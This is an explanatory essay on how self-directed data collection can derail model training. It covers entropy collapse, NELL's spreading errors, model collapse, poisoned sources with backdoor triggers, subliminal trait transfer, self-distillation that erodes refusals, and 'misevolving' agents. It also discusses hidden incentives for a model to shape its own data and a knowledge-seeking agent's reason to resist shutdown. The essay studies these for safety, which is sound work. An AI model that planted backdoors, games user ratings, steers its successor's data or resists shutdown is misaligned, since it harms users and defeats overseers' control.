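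POET needs a lot of computation. One run of the enhanced version took about 12 days on 750 processor cores, for a simple walker in two dimensions. Testing every agent on every other course adds to the computation, since 40 agents require 40 × 39 = 1,560 tests. Wang and colleagues reduced the total computation by about 20%, partly by accepting a visiting agent only if it beat the best of the resident agent's last five scores. This also made it harder for an agent to take over a course by luck.

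### Lost exploration in language models

Language models trained by reinforcement learning also stop exploring, a problem already familiar from robots and games. Researchers track this by measuring entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over possible next words. Training makes successful choices more likely, which lowers entropy, so the model tries fewer alternatives and finds fewer new successes. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps and the agent stopped exploring.

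The effect builds up over a long task. Suppose a session involves ten choices and the assistant takes its usual option 95% of the time at each. It will depart from its usual path at least once in about 40% of sessions (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If it takes the usual option 99% of the time, that falls to about 10%.

Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, describe a remedy for an agent that researches questions on the web using text and images. They don't treat every fall in entropy as a fault, because a model should become more confident as it improves. Their system reports a collapse only when entropy has fallen sharply and the score has stopped rising:

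H(u − w) − H(u) ≥ δ_H and |a(u) − a(u − w)| ≤ δ_a

Here H and a are the recent averages of entropy and answer score at training step u, w is the number of steps between the two measurements, and δ_H and δ_a are thresholds that the builder chooses. If both conditions hold for several checks in a row, the system goes back to a version of the model from before the collapse, adds a stronger reward for entropy and trains more slowly.

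In the main run, Tai and colleagues resumed training from step 20 with a different entropy reward and learning rate. By step 25, the resumed model had a higher validation score than the original run, which suggests that the original run had stopped learning too early. But this is a single run, and it isn't clear which change helped. Too much entropy is also harmful, because the model's actions become incoherent.

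Other methods add variety more selectively. *PAEC* (2026) raises entropy only where the model makes an important decision. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes bonuses for final answers that the model has rarely given. A similar bonus could reward the web assistant for completing a purchase at a shop it seldom uses.

By increasing entropy, these methods can help the assistant try a different button, but like a reserved share of visits, they won't add a shop to the list. *PAEC* cites evidence that, in some settings, reinforcement learning may mainly make a model more likely to use lines of reasoning it already had, rather than create new abilities.

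### How closely to guide the search

Keeping a search useful conflicts with leaving room for stepping stones. Suppose a museum's website sells timed tickets through a calendar. Nobody asks the assistant for museum tickets, but it would learn from the calendar how to choose delivery slots. A rule that admits only pages resembling users' tasks would exclude the museum. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes this as the fundamental problem with objectives, because they often penalise steps that don't resemble the goal. A looser rule would admit the museum, along with the online card game and thousands of other useless sites. Training on all of them could also make the assistant's behaviour drift away from what users need.

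One solution is to set a loose rule for what data the system may try and a strict rule for what it keeps. The system would train a separate copy of the assistant on the museum's site, test it on delivery slots and other real tasks, and add the data to the main training set only if the copy did better. POET similarly tests agents on other courses, so it can find useful skills without anyone having to predict which course agents will learn them on.

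Like the test with and without a sub-goal's data, this test misses stepping stones that help only after a further step, so the system can keep rejected data and test it again later. People can also help to choose. The 2012 work proposes that people pick the most promising candidates produced by novelty search, since people seem to be good at recognising stepping stones even without knowing where those will lead.

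*Enhanced POET* judges a course's novelty by whether the existing agents rank in a different order on it, which is more useful than judging by appearance. An agent that walks with one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground but does well among high stumps, so stumps change the ranking. The web assistant's builders could save several versions and run them all on a new site. If the versions rank in the same order as on familiar shops, the site probably poses no new kind of challenge, however strange it looks. In the original POET's setting, this measure produced as much variety as one designed by hand, but used about 82% more computation.

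The right amount of exploration depends on how many useful sources remain undiscovered, which nobody knows in advance. It seems sensible to start with a little exploration, such as the 5% in the shopping example, and increase it when progress stalls. Tai and colleagues treat entropy similarly, because too much pressure to explore early in training can stop a model from building on what has just worked.

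### Telling a stuck loop from a finished one

A loop's score can stop improving because the loop is stuck or because it has learned everything available. Falling entropy doesn't distinguish the two cases, because a model that had just mastered its task could meet both of Tai and colleagues' conditions.

Builders should first check that the score is computed correctly. In Montezuma's Revenge, the score counter overflowed above one million, and the software treated this as a loss of a million points. No method before Go-Explore had scored highly enough to reveal the fault. If the researchers had not fixed it, training would have penalized Go-Explore for passing one million points.

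The next thing to examine is the record of where the data came from. In the shopping example, the score stays at 70%, every session takes place at X, and the estimate for Y dates from the last visit there. This loop may well be stuck, because the evidence that Y is worse comes from a weaker version of the assistant. A loop that has recently tried many different shops and improved at none of them is more likely to be near its limit.

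A data-collection loop can stall because it has run out of new tasks or because it cannot learn the ones it finds. *Enhanced POET* measures progress by counting the tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for all the agents so far and that an agent later solved. If this count stops rising because no suitable tasks are appearing, the system needs more sources of tasks. If suitable tasks appear but remain unsolved, it may need intermediate tasks or a different training method.

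The strongest test is to change the loop and see whether it improves. The builders can continue training one copy of the assistant as before, and give a second copy the same amount of training but include sessions at shops picked at random from outside the loop's usual sources. They then compare the two copies on a third set of shops. If the second copy does clearly better, the loop was stuck.

If it does no better, the loop may be finished, or the builders may have picked the wrong shops. Suppose that one unused shop in ten would help. A random sample of 20 would miss all the useful ones 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), and a sample of 30 would miss them 4% of the time. At 200 visits per shop, these samples require 4,000 and 6,000 sessions. The builders also need to repeat the test from time to time, because new shops can provide useful data even after the loop has finished.

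## Checking collected data for spreading errors and lost variety

Searching unfamiliar sources can free a stuck loop, but it also brings in data that nobody has checked. Over many rounds, one false example can lead the system to accept others, and rare kinds of example can disappear from the training data. NELL (Never-Ending Language Learner), a Carnegie Mellon program that began reading the web continuously in January 2010, is a useful case of spreading errors because its builders published its mistakes as well as its successes.

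### How NELL learned from its own facts

NELL built a database of facts about categories, such as that baseball is a sport, and about relations, such as which team an athlete plays for. Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, describe its first 67 days. People supplied 123 categories and 55 relations, with 10 to 15 examples of each. NELL then repeated three steps:

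1. Four components proposed new facts. One learned phrases that appear around known examples, such as "mayor of X" for cities, and looked for other words in the same position. Another did the same with lists and tables on web pages. A third classified names by their form, such as their last word. The fourth learned rules for combining facts, for example that an athlete in the NBA plays basketball.
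2. A fixed program accepted a candidate if one component was more than 90% confident of it or if several components proposed it.
3. The components retrained on the enlarged database.

For the first component, confidence depended on the number c of learned phrases in which a candidate appeared:

confidence = 1 − 0.5ᶜ

The formula gives 87.5% for three phrases and 93.8% for four, so four phrases were enough without support from another component. It treats the phrases as independent evidence, but NELL could have learned all four from the same false fact.

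Tom Mitchell, one of NELL's builders, illustrates the danger, which researchers call semantic drift, in the talk *Never Ending Language Learning*. Starting from cities such as Paris and Seattle, a program learns the phrases "mayor of X" and "live in X". These phrases lead it to San Francisco and Berlin, but "live in X" also leads it to "denial". From "denial" the program learns "traits such as X", which adds "anxiety" and "selfishness" to the list of cities.

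The blog Moral Machines (2010) reproduces a New York Times article about a similar mistake in NELL itself. NELL identified pies, breads and cakes accurately until it classified "Internet cookies" as a baked good. It had read "I deleted my Internet cookies", so when it read "I deleted my files", it classified files as baked goods too. Mitchell, who called the result "this whole avalanche of mistakes", corrected the first error by hand and restarted NELL's learning about baked goods.

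### Constraints and human correction

To limit drift, the builders marked some categories as mutually exclusive, so a beverage could not also be a city. Known members of one category served as counterexamples for the categories it excluded. The builders also specified which categories each relation could connect.

These constraints help only when the system has already classified something correctly. NELL apparently had too little information about the Internet to detect the cookie mistake. An early mistake could even make NELL reject correct facts later, because the 2010 version kept every fact it had accepted and rejected new candidates that conflicted with them.

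Requiring two components to agree works best when they make independent mistakes. If each independently accepts 10% of false candidates, both will accept only 1% of them. But if the second component repeats half of the first one's mistakes, both will accept 5%. NELL's components shared some mistakes. One component used the accepted fact that cookies are baked goods to learn the phrase "X are enabled in", then proposed "persistent cookies" as a baked good. Another approved it because it ended in "cookies".

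At first, people only approved or rejected NELL's proposed rules, which took a few minutes after every ten rounds. Later, visitors to its website could report false facts, and NELL could remove them. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) reports that people made 85,088 corrections during the first 802 rounds, or about 2.4 a month for each category or relation.

### NELL's precision over time

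Precision is the share of accepted facts that are true. Carlson and colleagues divided the first 66 rounds into three periods and had people judge 100 random facts from each. They also judged 25 facts per period for each of 14 categories and relations, some of which appear below.

| Category or relation | Precision, rounds 1–22 (%) | Rounds 23–44 (%) | Rounds 45–66 (%) | Facts accepted, rounds 45–66 |
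|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90 | 71 | 57 | 76,116 |
| Record labels | 100 | 100 | 100 | 748 |
| Cities | 92 | 80 | 96 | 1,002 |
| Magazines | 96 | 68 | 80 | 664 |
| Trophies won by teams | 88 | 72 | 44 | 174 |
| Types of product | 28 | 44 | 20 | 195 |
| Card games | 40 | 20 | 0 | 2,472 |

NELL accepted fewer facts in each later period, but these percentages imply that the number of false ones rose from about 8,900 to 22,600 and then 32,700. Carlson and colleagues say this happened because NELL found the easiest facts first and because its mistakes led to more mistakes, but they did not measure how much each contributed.

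The differences between categories matter as much as the overall decline. Casino spam filled the card-game category with strings such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list". The product-type relation had a weak constraint that allowed almost anything as its second item, so NELL accepted "PC" as Microsoft Office's product type.

Later tests, which measured something different, found that NELL became more accurate over the years. Mitchell and colleagues took versions of NELL from 12 points up to November 2016, had each version propose new facts, and scored that version's 1,000 most confident proposals for each of 31 categories and relations. In the team's November 2014 test, 85% of the top ten proposals for each category or relation were correct. By then NELL had more components and had received tens of thousands of corrections, so these results don't show that the original loop would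 have recovered without help.

Precision still varied widely. Among the top 1,000 proposals, it was well above 95% for rivers and body parts but well below 50% for machine-learning authors, partly because NELL had no closely related category, such as authors in other branches of computer science, to supply counterexamples. NELL had also classified phrases ending in "layer", including "cloud layer", as positions in sports teams.

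NELL chose what to learn far less deliberately than a goal-directed system would. In *Raising a Computer*, Mitchell lists "Goals, subgoals, focus of attention" among the abilities it lacked, along with an understanding of time and reflection on its own skill. For example, Mitchell and colleagues report that NELL kept looking for new countries even though it had found no useful ones for a year. Continuing to search a nearly complete category can also produce errors, as when NELL proposed "counter earth" as a planet.

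### A simple model of spreading errors

Suppose a database starts with 50 false facts and each round multiplies their number by m. After n rounds,

false facts = 50 × mⁿ

After ten rounds, the 50 grow to about 690 if m is 1.3 and fall to about 5 if m is 0.8. All the numbers here are invented.

The multiplier depends on how fast errors spread and how fast the builders remove them. Let r be the number of further false facts that each false fact leads the system to accept in a round, and let d be the share of all false facts that checks then remove:

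m = (1 + r) × (1 − d)

With r = 0.3 and no removals, m is 1.3. Checks have to remove 23% of false facts in every round to keep their number from growing, and 38% to bring m down to 0.8. If better constraints halve r to 0.15, those figures fall to 13% and 30%. A system that never removes a fact, such as NELL in 2010, cannot get m below 1.

Weak or overlapping evidence raises r, while mutually exclusive categories and independent confirmation lower it. A stricter threshold also lowers r but excludes true facts that few pages mention. Human correction raises d, especially if removing one false fact also removes any facts that depended on it.

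Ordinary mistakes also keep adding false facts. If they add 20 in each round and m is 0.8, the total settles at 20 / (1 − 0.8) = 100. The multiplier can also differ between categories. Suppose 90 false facts are in categories with a multiplier of 0.8 and ten are in a category with a multiplier of 1.3. Ignoring new false facts from ordinary mistakes, the total falls from 100 to about 65 after four rounds, then climbs to about 148 after ten because errors in the last category keep multiplying. The early fall can look like success, so builders need to measure errors separately for each category or source.

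### Model collapse

Generated data can also spread errors, as R-Zero's falling label accuracy suggests, and it can lose variety even when every example is correct. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) studies models trained on the output of earlier models. In early model collapse, a model loses information about rare cases. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less.

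Rare cases go first because a finite sample can miss them. If a kind of example has probability q and the model generates M examples, the chance that none is of that kind is

(1 − q)ᴹ

Suppose one request in 1,000 to the web assistant is for a repeat prescription. If a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates 1,000 practice requests, there is a 37% chance that none is for a repeat prescription. If none is, a next model that trains only on those requests and reproduces their frequencies exactly will never generate one. After ten rounds of generation and training, the chance that the request has disappeared is about 84%. A request that makes up 10% of the data is almost certain to survive all ten rounds.

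Real models also introduce errors because they cannot represent the data perfectly and training doesn't find the best parameters. Shumailov and colleagues tested the combined effect by fine-tuning successive generations of OPT-125m, a small language model, on text produced by the generation before. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Training on real text lowered it from 115 to 34. Without original text, later generations did 20 to 28 points worse. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the loss was minor.

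The evidence for the 10% is weaker than it looks because those models also trained for ten passes instead of five. The text generation method also favoured the most probable continuations, which may have reduced variety faster than random sampling would.

### Adding generated data to real data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that most earlier experiments discarded old data in each round. They trained small language models on children's stories, then trained new models on stories generated by the previous ones. The error on test stories rose with every round when generated stories replaced the old data, but stayed level or fell when generated stories were added to the old data. Making the replacement dataset as large as the combined one slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it, so quantity alone doesn't explain the difference.

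They explain the result with linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Compared with the first model's error, the average error after n rounds is

replacing: n

adding: 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

When data accumulates, the noise from round i affects 1/i of the training set, so its contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/i². Added over all rounds, these contributions never exceed π²/6, about 1.64. After ten rounds, the error is about 1.55 times that of a single round if new data is added to the old, compared with 10 times if it replaces the old.

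The method preserves averages better than rare details. On photographs of faces, adding data slowed the decline but did not prevent it, and the models apparently stopped generating details such as glasses. The language experiment was also an easy test of whether variety is lost, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories at a kindergarten reading level.

In 2026 researchers broadly agree that replacing all real data with generated data is harmful. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train on generated data alone. Researchers disagree about mixtures of the two. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome, whereas *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving. Both claims can be true, because a little real data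 can keep errors from growing without limit even if a little generated data keeps them from shrinking as the dataset grows.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from different definitions of collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it as error that keeps growing. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as error much larger than the same amount of natural data would produce. In the regression example, ten rounds of real data would reduce the error to less than a tenth of its starting value. When nine of the ten rounds add generated data, the error instead rises to 1.55 times its starting value. Accumulating data therefore avoids collapse by the first definition but not by the second. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) similarly argues that accumulating data cannot improve performance over the rounds.

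Training order may also matter. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) finds that training on a mixture leaves a lasting error that training in two stages can avoid. This result also concerns linear regression, so it may not carry over to language models. None of these results rules out gains from generated data filtered by a reliable checker, since the checker adds information. The web assistant's builders should keep their original recordings, continue to collect real sessions, and compare each generated batch with an equal amount of real data when they have the resources.

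### Poisoned sources

A poisoned source contains material that someone has planted to change the models that train on it. For example, a dishonest shop might publish pages that train the web assistant to favour its products. One aim of poisoning is to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger such as a particular phrase.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of malicious documents needed for an attack stayed nearly constant across models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (pieces of words). The largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the share that had to be malicious fell by a similar factor. The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Today's leading models may behave differently,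 but builders can't rely on a large dataset to dilute malicious documents.

An attacker can also exploit a system that picks its own sources by writing pages that its selection method will prefer. Suppose the assistant's crawler rates a million pages, 100 of them poisoned, and keeps the top-scoring 1%. If the poisoned pages score like any others, about one gets through. If the attacker has written them to score well, all 100 may get through, making up 1% of the kept pages instead of 0.01%. The casino spam in NELL's database shows that a source can do damage even when nobody is targeting the system.

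### Auditing samples and keeping a reference set

The most direct check is to have people judge a random sample of each round's new data. With 100 facts sampled per period, the standard error of NELL's estimated precision was three to five percentage points, small enough to reveal the overall decline. But card games made up 3% of the facts in the last period, so a random sample of 100 would include about three facts about them, too few to judge that category. Builders should therefore sample each category and source separately.

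Audits miss rare problems. If 100 of ten million documents are poisoned, an audit of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including any of them. People can also approve plausible errors, such as a returns policy that was correct last year. And they can't tell what has disappeared from the data by checking a sample of what the system collected.

To use people's time better, Carlson and colleagues suggest asking them about phrases. Rejecting "X are enabled in" as a sign of baked goods takes seconds and prevents every mistake the phrase would have caused. Software can also estimate accuracy from how often different classifiers agree. If two classifiers make independent mistakes at rates e₁ and e₂, then

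agreement = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂

If three classifiers make mistakes independently and each is right more than half the time, their error rates can be calculated from how often each pair agrees. In an invented example, agreement of 74%, 66% and 62% implies error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. On 15 of NELL's categories, methods that allowed for some shared mistakes estimated accuracy to within one percentage point on average. Shared mistakes count as agreement and can make the estimated error rates too low, so copies of one language model would probably work poorly here.

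A fixed reference set gives the loop a standard that it cannot change. Before the loop starts, the builders collect real examples with trusted answers and keep them out of the training data. After each round, they run the loop's checker on this set. If the checker starts accepting answers that people had marked as wrong, it has become less accurate, even if it agrees perfectly with the newest data.

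The set goes out of date as shops change, so builders need to add new examples while keeping the old ones for comparison. The set also misses backdoors whose triggers it doesn't contain, and changes in the model's values that its examples don't test. Builders need to include rare cases deliberately, since a random set of 1,000 requests would contain about one repeat prescription.

### Measuring variety and recording origins

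Entropy can measure how evenly the data covers different kinds of example, but it barely changes when a rare kind disappears. If a kind of request that makes up 0.1% of the data is lost, entropy falls by only about 0.01 bits. The web assistant's builders would do better to list the kinds of request in their reference set and count how many still appear in each round's data, though this count would miss any kinds not on the list.

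Errors can add variety to a dataset, so more variety isn't always better. Shumailov and colleagues found that later generations of models produced more of the text the original model considered likely, but also some that it would never have produced. A measure of variety could therefore stay the same while errors replaced rare genuine cases, so builders should check the unusual examples separately.

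The records that a provenance rule requires also help repair the damage from errors, especially if they list the earlier examples that each new example depended on. NELL kept the evidence for each fact. With a complete record, someone removing "Internet cookies" from the baked goods could also find the phrases and facts that followed from it.

Such records can still be incomplete or misleading. For example, a page from a respected website may contain text that a model wrote. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that existing remedies for collapse assume that the builder controls the loop, knows which model generated the data, or has labels. A crawler on the open web may not meet any of these conditions. Even when a record correctly identifies a source, the source's claims may be false.

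Deleting a bad example from the database does not remove what the model has already learned from it. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), every new version starts from the same base model, rather than the previous version, and trains on all the verified data so far. A builder who finds a poisoned source can therefore remove its examples, along with any that depended on them, and train again from the base model. This requires more computation as the dataset grows, and it works only if the base model is clean.

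## Checking whether the system's goals and values shift

A model's goals and values here mean its stable tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests or favouring one shop. Training can change these in ways its builders don't want, even if every example in the dataset is correct and properly sourced. The web assistant, for example, might learn from thousands of successful purchases and gradually become more willing to accept warranties that its users never asked for. In *Supervising AIs Improving AIs*, a research agenda from 2023, Quintin Pope, Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler argue that a model's behaviour comes mostly from its training data, so a system that chooses data also shapes the tendencies of its successor, which then chooses data for the next version.

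### Why supervise data before algorithms

An AI system could improve its successor by changing the data or by changing the training algorithm, which includes the architecture, settings and loss function. Pope and colleagues give three reasons for supervising changes to the data first:

1. Most changes to algorithms are "value neutral". An older network design may learn less from its prompt than a newer one, but it is unlikely to be more hostile to users.
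2. Language models were far from human level at AI research in 2023, but already at or above it on many simple data-curation tasks.
3. A new algorithm is unlikely to interfere much with existing alignment techniques. Developers could replace a central part of a model's architecture and still train it on human feedback.

The point about curation has held up, since models now filter web text at enormous scale. The contrast with research has weakened, because systems such as ASI-Evolve now adjust model designs as well as data. Supervision of changes to algorithms can therefore no longer wait until models are good enough to make them.

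Whether algorithms are value neutral depends partly on what counts as data. Pope and colleagues treat the brain's inborn reward system as closer to a way of labelling data than to an architecture. If a reward function in reinforcement learning also counts as data, it is easier to defend the claim that algorithms are value neutral, but mainly because of how "data" has been defined.

### Subliminal learning

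Experiments on subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from data that never mentions it, test the claim more directly. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a student on the rest. The student, which began as a copy of the same model, then often named the teacher's animal as its favourite.

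A short calculation shows how this can happen. Say the trait comes from a small change v to the teacher's parameters. On any prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the original model's by about Jv, where the matrix J records how much each output changes with each parameter. One small step of training on the teacher's output, with squared error as the loss, moves the student's parameters in the direction JᵀJv. The dot product of this direction with v is

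v · JᵀJv = ‖Jv‖²

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, even if the prompts have nothing to do with animals. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind. It requires both models to start from the same parameters, and it doesn't guarantee that the student will express the trait.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that whether the student picks up the trait can depend on training settings. LoRA leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose rank limits how complex a change it can make. The table shows the percentage of a Qwen student's answers that mentioned wolves after it trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves. Without this training, the figure was 8.9%. A system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the user's message,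 and here it tells the model its name.

| System prompt in training | System prompt in test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen" | Same | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 22.0 |
| "You are ChatGPT" | Same | 61.0 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 17.9 |
| "You are ChatGPT" | "You are Qwen" | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the parameters, but the conclusion in their title now looks too strong. *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that found the effect at every rank, and also when all parameters were trained, once the learning rate and amount of data were right. Either way, the data determined which animal the student preferred. The algorithm's settings determined how strong that preference was, so a builder who changes only the settings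 can still change a model's values.

Researchers picked the trait and the prompts, so none of these models chose its own data. But data-seeking systems often meet the condition of a shared starting point, and a proposer and solver that begin as copies of one model meet it exactly.

### Losing refusals through self-distillation

Training methods can also interfere with alignment, contrary to what Pope and colleagues expected of new algorithms. Self-distillation trains a model to answer without a hint as it would with one. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeated this over many rounds, using each newly trained model as the next teacher. They started with 20 harmful requests that Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B refused or answered safely, and used harmless phrases such as "Excellent" as hints.

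They then tested the models on 440 different unsafe requests. With "Excellent" as the hint, Qwen3's compliance rate rose from 31% to 97% and Phi-4's from 26% to 94%. Even "I like Owls" raised Phi-4's rate to 89%. The hint "Do not help with my request" left compliance about the same or lowered it, so repeated training alone doesn't explain the rise. These figures come from the stage of training with the worst combined safety scores, so a typical run may end with a smaller shift in behaviour.

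The figures differed greatly between training methods. The highest came from training on answers that the model wrote with the hint. When it trained on answers written without the hint, compliance with "Excellent" reached 47 to 57%. This comparison changes both the answers and the loss function, so the algorithm alone may not explain all of the difference.

The experiment resembles data seeking because the model supplied its own training answers, but the researchers chose the requests. Randomly generated harmless requests did not cause the problem, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues had to search for harmless ones that did, using answers from a model they had already misaligned. Training on those requests raised compliance to as much as 83% in Qwen3 and 70% in Phi-4. There is no reason for a data-seeking loop to include such a search, but it could still select similar requests by accident if they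 raised the score it was optimising.

### How a biased filter could strengthen its own bias

Pope and colleagues describe another way for a small fault to grow, which needs no unusual training method:

1. A model trains on human writing and acquires a slight bias against a demographic group.
2. Its builders ask it to clean the training data by removing texts that are "factually implausible".
3. The model finds favourable texts about the group slightly less plausible than hostile ones, so it removes more of them.
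4. A new model trains on what is left, acquires a stronger bias, and filters the data again.

The same could happen with any mild preference, including a belief, a political attitude or a style of writing. It becomes more likely as people hand over more of the filtering to models. Yang and colleagues suggest that stronger models could design their own quality classifiers and refine them without human intervention.

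Keeping the original archive limits this kind of bias, much as keeping real data limits model collapse. In an invented example, 52% of the texts about a group are hostile. In each round, the model removes favourable texts at a rate of 0.2 times the hostile share, and hostile texts at 0.2 times the favourable share, so the first round removes 10.4% of the favourable texts and 9.6% of the hostile ones. If each new model filters what the last one left, the hostile share reaches 56% after ten rounds and 66% after 20. By then the filter has also deleted nearly nine-tenths of the texts, so a real loop would be adding new ones, which could slow or speed up the shift. If each new model instead filters the complete original archive, the hostile share settles just above 52%.

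Pope and colleagues reported no experiment on this mechanism. Kim and colleagues came closest to testing it in October 2026. They trained models called curators to name the owl as their favourite animal, then gave them 8,000 photographs with human-written captions. Each photograph had eight versions that differed only slightly in cropping, colour and compression. The curators kept the version that made the caption most probable, and their instructions didn't mention owls. New models, called students, trained on the selected images and captions. Kim and colleagues then asked the students to choose among eight animals, without showing them any images.

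A model can pass on a preference purely through what it selects. Students of owl-preferring curators chose the owl more often than students of neutral curators did. For Qwen3-VL, the rates were 39.1% and 28.6%, but for three other models the difference was only 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points. A more sensitive measure, based on the probability of each answer, showed a shift in all four models. In 235 of 240 comparisons, the curators' selections affected this measure more than random selections with the same number of changed images did.

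The evidence that a slight bias grows is much weaker. When curators had trained on answers that named the owl only half the time, the effect shrank, and no model met Kim and colleagues' criterion. Kim and colleagues also had students select images for another generation, the loop that Pope and colleagues describe. In that test, two models did not meet the criterion, and the other two failed checks on the quality of their answers. The preference reached a second generation when students wrote new captions, most clearly in Qwen3-VL, where owl answers rose by seven points. All these preferences came from deliberate training, so nobody yet knows whether a naturally occurring bias would spread the same way.

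### Behaving well once and staying stable

Most alignment training rewards a model for good behaviour in a single conversation. Pope and colleagues call the ability to satisfy people's preferences in one interaction a first-order value. A second-order value is the ability to keep doing so over many rounds of interaction and learning. The web assistant could refuse every unauthorised purchase at release but lose that habit after 20 rounds of training on data it had collected. Testing the released version more thoroughly would not reveal this, because such tests don't measure how the model responds to further training.

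In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied such changes in agents that improve themselves, and coined the term "misevolution" for harmful changes. Their experiments include three systems that make their own training tasks, none of which is designed to train on harmful material. Absolute Zero invents and solves programming problems, AgentGen creates environments and planning tasks, and SEAgent practises using a computer on tasks based on its recent failures.

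Shao and colleagues found that all the Absolute Zero and AgentGen models became less safe on the benchmarks they used. In a separate run, they tested two Absolute Zero models every ten steps for 200 steps, and the share of safe responses gradually fell. SEAgent had refused some harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, but after training it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

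These are the most relevant results for data seeking, but they don't isolate the effect of choosing data. Shao and colleagues compared each model with its earlier version, and they cite a finding that ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's safety. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to train a copy of the same model for as long on programming problems written by people.

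Agents can also change without any training. When a programming agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B consulted strategies it had summarised from its past work, its rate of refusing to write malicious code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. In a simulated customer-service job, another agent behaved steadily until about the 60th round, then suddenly became much less safe. It had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. These agents stored experience in memory instead of training on it, so they only resemble data-seeking systems. But a web assistant that trained on its highest-rated sessions could learn the same lesson.

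### When a system gains a reason to influence its data

The shifts described so far are side effects, but a system could also benefit from changing the data it will later receive. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift happens when an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs, as when a recommender changes what its users like. The incentive is hidden if the inner training loop does not reward the algorithm for such changes but some other part of the system does.

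They tested for it with a game in which a learner effectively plays against its future self. One action gives more reward now, while the other gives less now and more in the next step. A learner that trains only on immediate reward should always take the first action. But when an outer loop copied the more successful learners, some ended up taking the second. Suppose the second action gives one point less now and three points more in the next step. After ten steps, a learner that always takes it will be 17 points ahead of one that always takes the first, so the outer loop will keep it.

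A data-seeking system has such an outer loop. Suppose the web assistant's builders keep whichever version completes the most tasks over a month. A version that frustrates users who make difficult requests until they stop asking would score well, because only the easy requests would remain. This can happen without the model representing it as a plan. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, called context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment so that a learner rarely benefits from inputs it has changed. The builders could similarly assign each version to a new random group of users every round, though this requires running several versions at once.

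A system's values also affect what it has reason to do. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagine a device that lets an agent rewrite what its sensors report. A reward-seeking agent would use the device to see the maximum reward forever. A knowledge-seeking agent, which values only what it learns, would have no use for the device because it can already predict anything it writes. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) defined a version of the knowledge-seeking agent that maximises expected information gain. Like the BALD measure for choosing data, this agent ignores random noise. It also avoids traps from which it could learn nothing more.

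A knowledge-seeking agent therefore has little reason to falsify its data. But it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it would learn nothing afterward. It also has no reason to protect its users, and might empty a customer's bank account just to see how the bank responds. These agents are mathematical ideals that no computer can run exactly, so they show what follows from valuing knowledge alone but don't predict how language models behave.

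In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight language models on statements about what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights, its goal or its family of related models. The statements expressed no preferences. In one test, each model set the mixture of training data for a successor. The data came in six equal groups, each teaching a different idea of the self, and the model could leave the shares equal or raise one group to half. A model chose to raise the group that taught the idea it had learned in 67% to 88% of responses, depending on the idea.

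The untrained models also left the shares equal only 33% of the time, so they often made some change. Training made the direction of those changes consistent. Hao and Ho asked about hypothetical choices and used one training run for each model and idea, so their results don't show that a model would alter real data. They do suggest that builders shouldn't let a model decide the mixture for its successor without review, even if the model has no stated goal of influencing that successor.

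### Choosing experiments without an agent's goals

One response is to keep predicting what could be learned from data separate from acting to obtain it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. It would combine a world model that produces theories to explain the available data with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would express their uncertainty as probabilities, and neither would have goals in the world or act on its own.

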